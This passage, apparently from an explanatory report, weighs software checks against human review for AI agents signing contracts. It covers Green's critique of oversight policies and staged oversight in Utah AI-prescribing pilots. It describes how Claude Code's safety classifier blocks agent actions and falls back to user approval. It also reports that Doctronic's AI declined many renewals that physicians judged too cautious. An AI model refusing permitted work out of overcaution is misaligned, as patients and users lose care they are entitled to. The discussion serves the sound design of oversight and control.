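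Even a cheap software check can lose the firm money, however, if it is inaccurate. If the software wrongly refuses 2% of the 882 good small contracts, the firm loses about €8,800 in gains, and the software must catch about a quarter of the bad ones to make up for that. Having a manager read all 900 would lose money even if she caught every bad one, because her time would cost €54,000 and the 18 bad contracts would lose the firm only €36,000.

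One objection is that a contract depends on preferences that the software may lack information about. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, used the answers of 205 participants to predict whether people would let an agent share particular data. Their model was right 66.9% of the time with no record of the person's earlier decisions, and a record of one to four earlier requests raised its accuracy by 10.8%. Overall accuracy was 85.1%, and it was 94.4% for the predictions with the highest confidence.

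This suggests that software can learn routine preferences fairly quickly. But the participants' choices were easier to predict because they were consistent and often resembled other people's. A model also can't learn from past approvals that a factory may close next spring. If it is trained on the decisions of a reviewer who approves everything, it will learn to do the same, and it will look accurate because its decisions match the reviewer's.

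The checker and the agent may also make the same mistake, especially if both run on the same model. Running the checker on a different model reduces this risk, and using ordinary software to calculate the length of the commitment reduces it further. Human reviewers also repeat the agent's mistakes, especially when they read its summary first.

Finally, someone must answer for the deal, though that person needn't sign each one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla Health, a company whose AI prescribes acne treatment, "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system. The company's terms of service may not exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. A firm could similarly name as responsible the director who chose the automatic check and accepted its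 test results, since she has far more influence over 900 contracts than a manager who clicks to approve each one.

Even the company that sells the classifier doesn't propose removing people altogether. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Green's argument against required oversight

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) questions whether officials should rely on human review at all. Governments often allow an algorithm to influence benefits, policing or sentencing on condition that a person makes the final decision. Green argues that people usually can't do what these policies require of them. Requiring human review makes a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to adopt, because everyone assumes the reviewer will catch its mistakes. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the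 vendor can blame the reviewer.

Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it at all and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case. Having reviewers record a judgement first and give written reasons might help, but Green thinks both measures need testing before a policy relies on them.

The same thing can happen inside a firm. A purchasing director might reject an agent that makes bad deals 10% of the time, then accept it once the vendor adds an approval button for a manager. If the manager catches 10% of the bad deals, their share falls from 10% to 9%, and the firm can blame the manager for those that get through.

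Green wrote about governments, whose decisions affect people who had no say in choosing the algorithm. A firm mostly risks its own money, so it has less need of public review, but it can still ask the vendor for evidence before buying. An untested automatic reviewer can give the same false comfort as a human one, so Green's argument isn't necessarily a reason to switch. If the agent is too unreliable to run alone and nobody can show that any check catches its mistakes, the firm shouldn't use it for those deals.

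### Combining software and people

Most practical designs use both software checks and human review. The next table applies three of them to the firm's 900 small contracts, 18 of which are bad. The software flags 80% of the bad contracts and 5% of the good ones. The manager catches 60% of the bad contracts and wrongly refuses 2% of the good ones. Their mistakes are unrelated, and the cost of running the software is small enough to ignore.

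| Design | Bad deals stopped | Loss prevented | Cost of reviews and lost good deals | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses every deal it flags | 14.4 | €28,800 | €22,100 | +€6,700 |
| Manager reviews only the flagged deals | 8.6 | €17,300 | €4,000 | +€13,300 |
| Manager reviews everything, and either can refuse | 16.6 | €33,100 | €84,400 | −€51,300 |

Having the manager review only the deals the software flags stops the fewest bad deals but leaves the firm best off, mainly because she approves good deals that the software would have refused. It may also help her concentrate, because about one in four of the deals she sees is bad, instead of one in 50, and people are less likely to miss things that are more common. She never sees the 3.6 bad deals the software overlooks, so someone should still read a random sample of the deals it doesn't flag.

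The ranking changes with the stakes. If each of 100 contracts could ruin the firm, it would be worth running both checks on every one.

When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to asking the user for approval. The classifier always blocks some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, and a user who wants to go ahead must leave the mode that uses the classifier or run the command personally. A purchasing system could likewise always block deals with uncapped liability, and return an agent to full human approval after several blocked deals with one supplier.

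### Oversight that loosens in stages

A firm doesn't have to choose one arrangement permanently. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a Utah pilot in which physicians gradually do less of the checking. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve each prescription before the patient receives it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
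2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This lasts at least eight weeks.
3. A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or one that the system refers to a person.

To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

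Stages limit how much damage an unproven system can do, and they let the state stop while physicians are still involved. But meeting each target proves less than it seems to. If one patient in 500 had a serious reaction, there would be an 82% chance that a stage with 100 patients had none. And a physician who approves everything without reading it agrees with the AI 100% of the time. Having two independent physicians makes this less likely, unless both become less careful.

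An earlier Utah pilot shows how agreement rates can make a system look better than it is. In the pilot, Doctronic's AI handles renewals of about 190 common medicines. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months.

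When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case and usually found the renewal appropriate, which raised the agreement rate to 97%. The second physician saw only the renewals the first had questioned, so the extra review could raise the rate but not lower it. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

The AI declined to renew in 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those decisions too cautious. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more. That may be right, but if physicians examine the declined cases more closely than the approvals, adjustments will tend to favor more approvals.

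About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet. The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates "do not, standing alone," show that the tool is safe to use independently. Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which learned of the pilot only after it had started, asked the state to suspend it.

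A firm could borrow the stages but use a stricter test for moving between them. The manager reviews each of the agent's first 100 deals, with 20 planted bad ones among them. Her agreement with the agent counts as evidence only if she refuses at least nine of the 20. A reviewer who catches 60% of bad deals has a 94% chance of passing, and one who catches 25% has a 4% chance. If she fails, the first stage did not test the agent, and the firm needs a different reviewer or a different check before it gives the agent more freedom.

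In the second stage, the agent closes small deals and the manager reads them within a week. This is riskier for contracts than for acne cream, because a firm often can't leave a contract the way a doctor can stop a treatment. The firm should therefore begin with deals it can cancel cheaply. Problems may also take longer to appear. A skin reaction may show within days, but an automatic renewal might not cost anything for two years, so eight weeks without an incident is weak evidence that the deals are sound.

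An agent must also be able to return to an earlier stage of review. Hsu and colleagues would normally withdraw an agent's assurance when its model changes in a way that could alter its tested behaviour, or when someone removes a critical control. If the firm's vendor replaces the model in March, the manager should go back to approving every deal, even if the old version no longer needed that by February.
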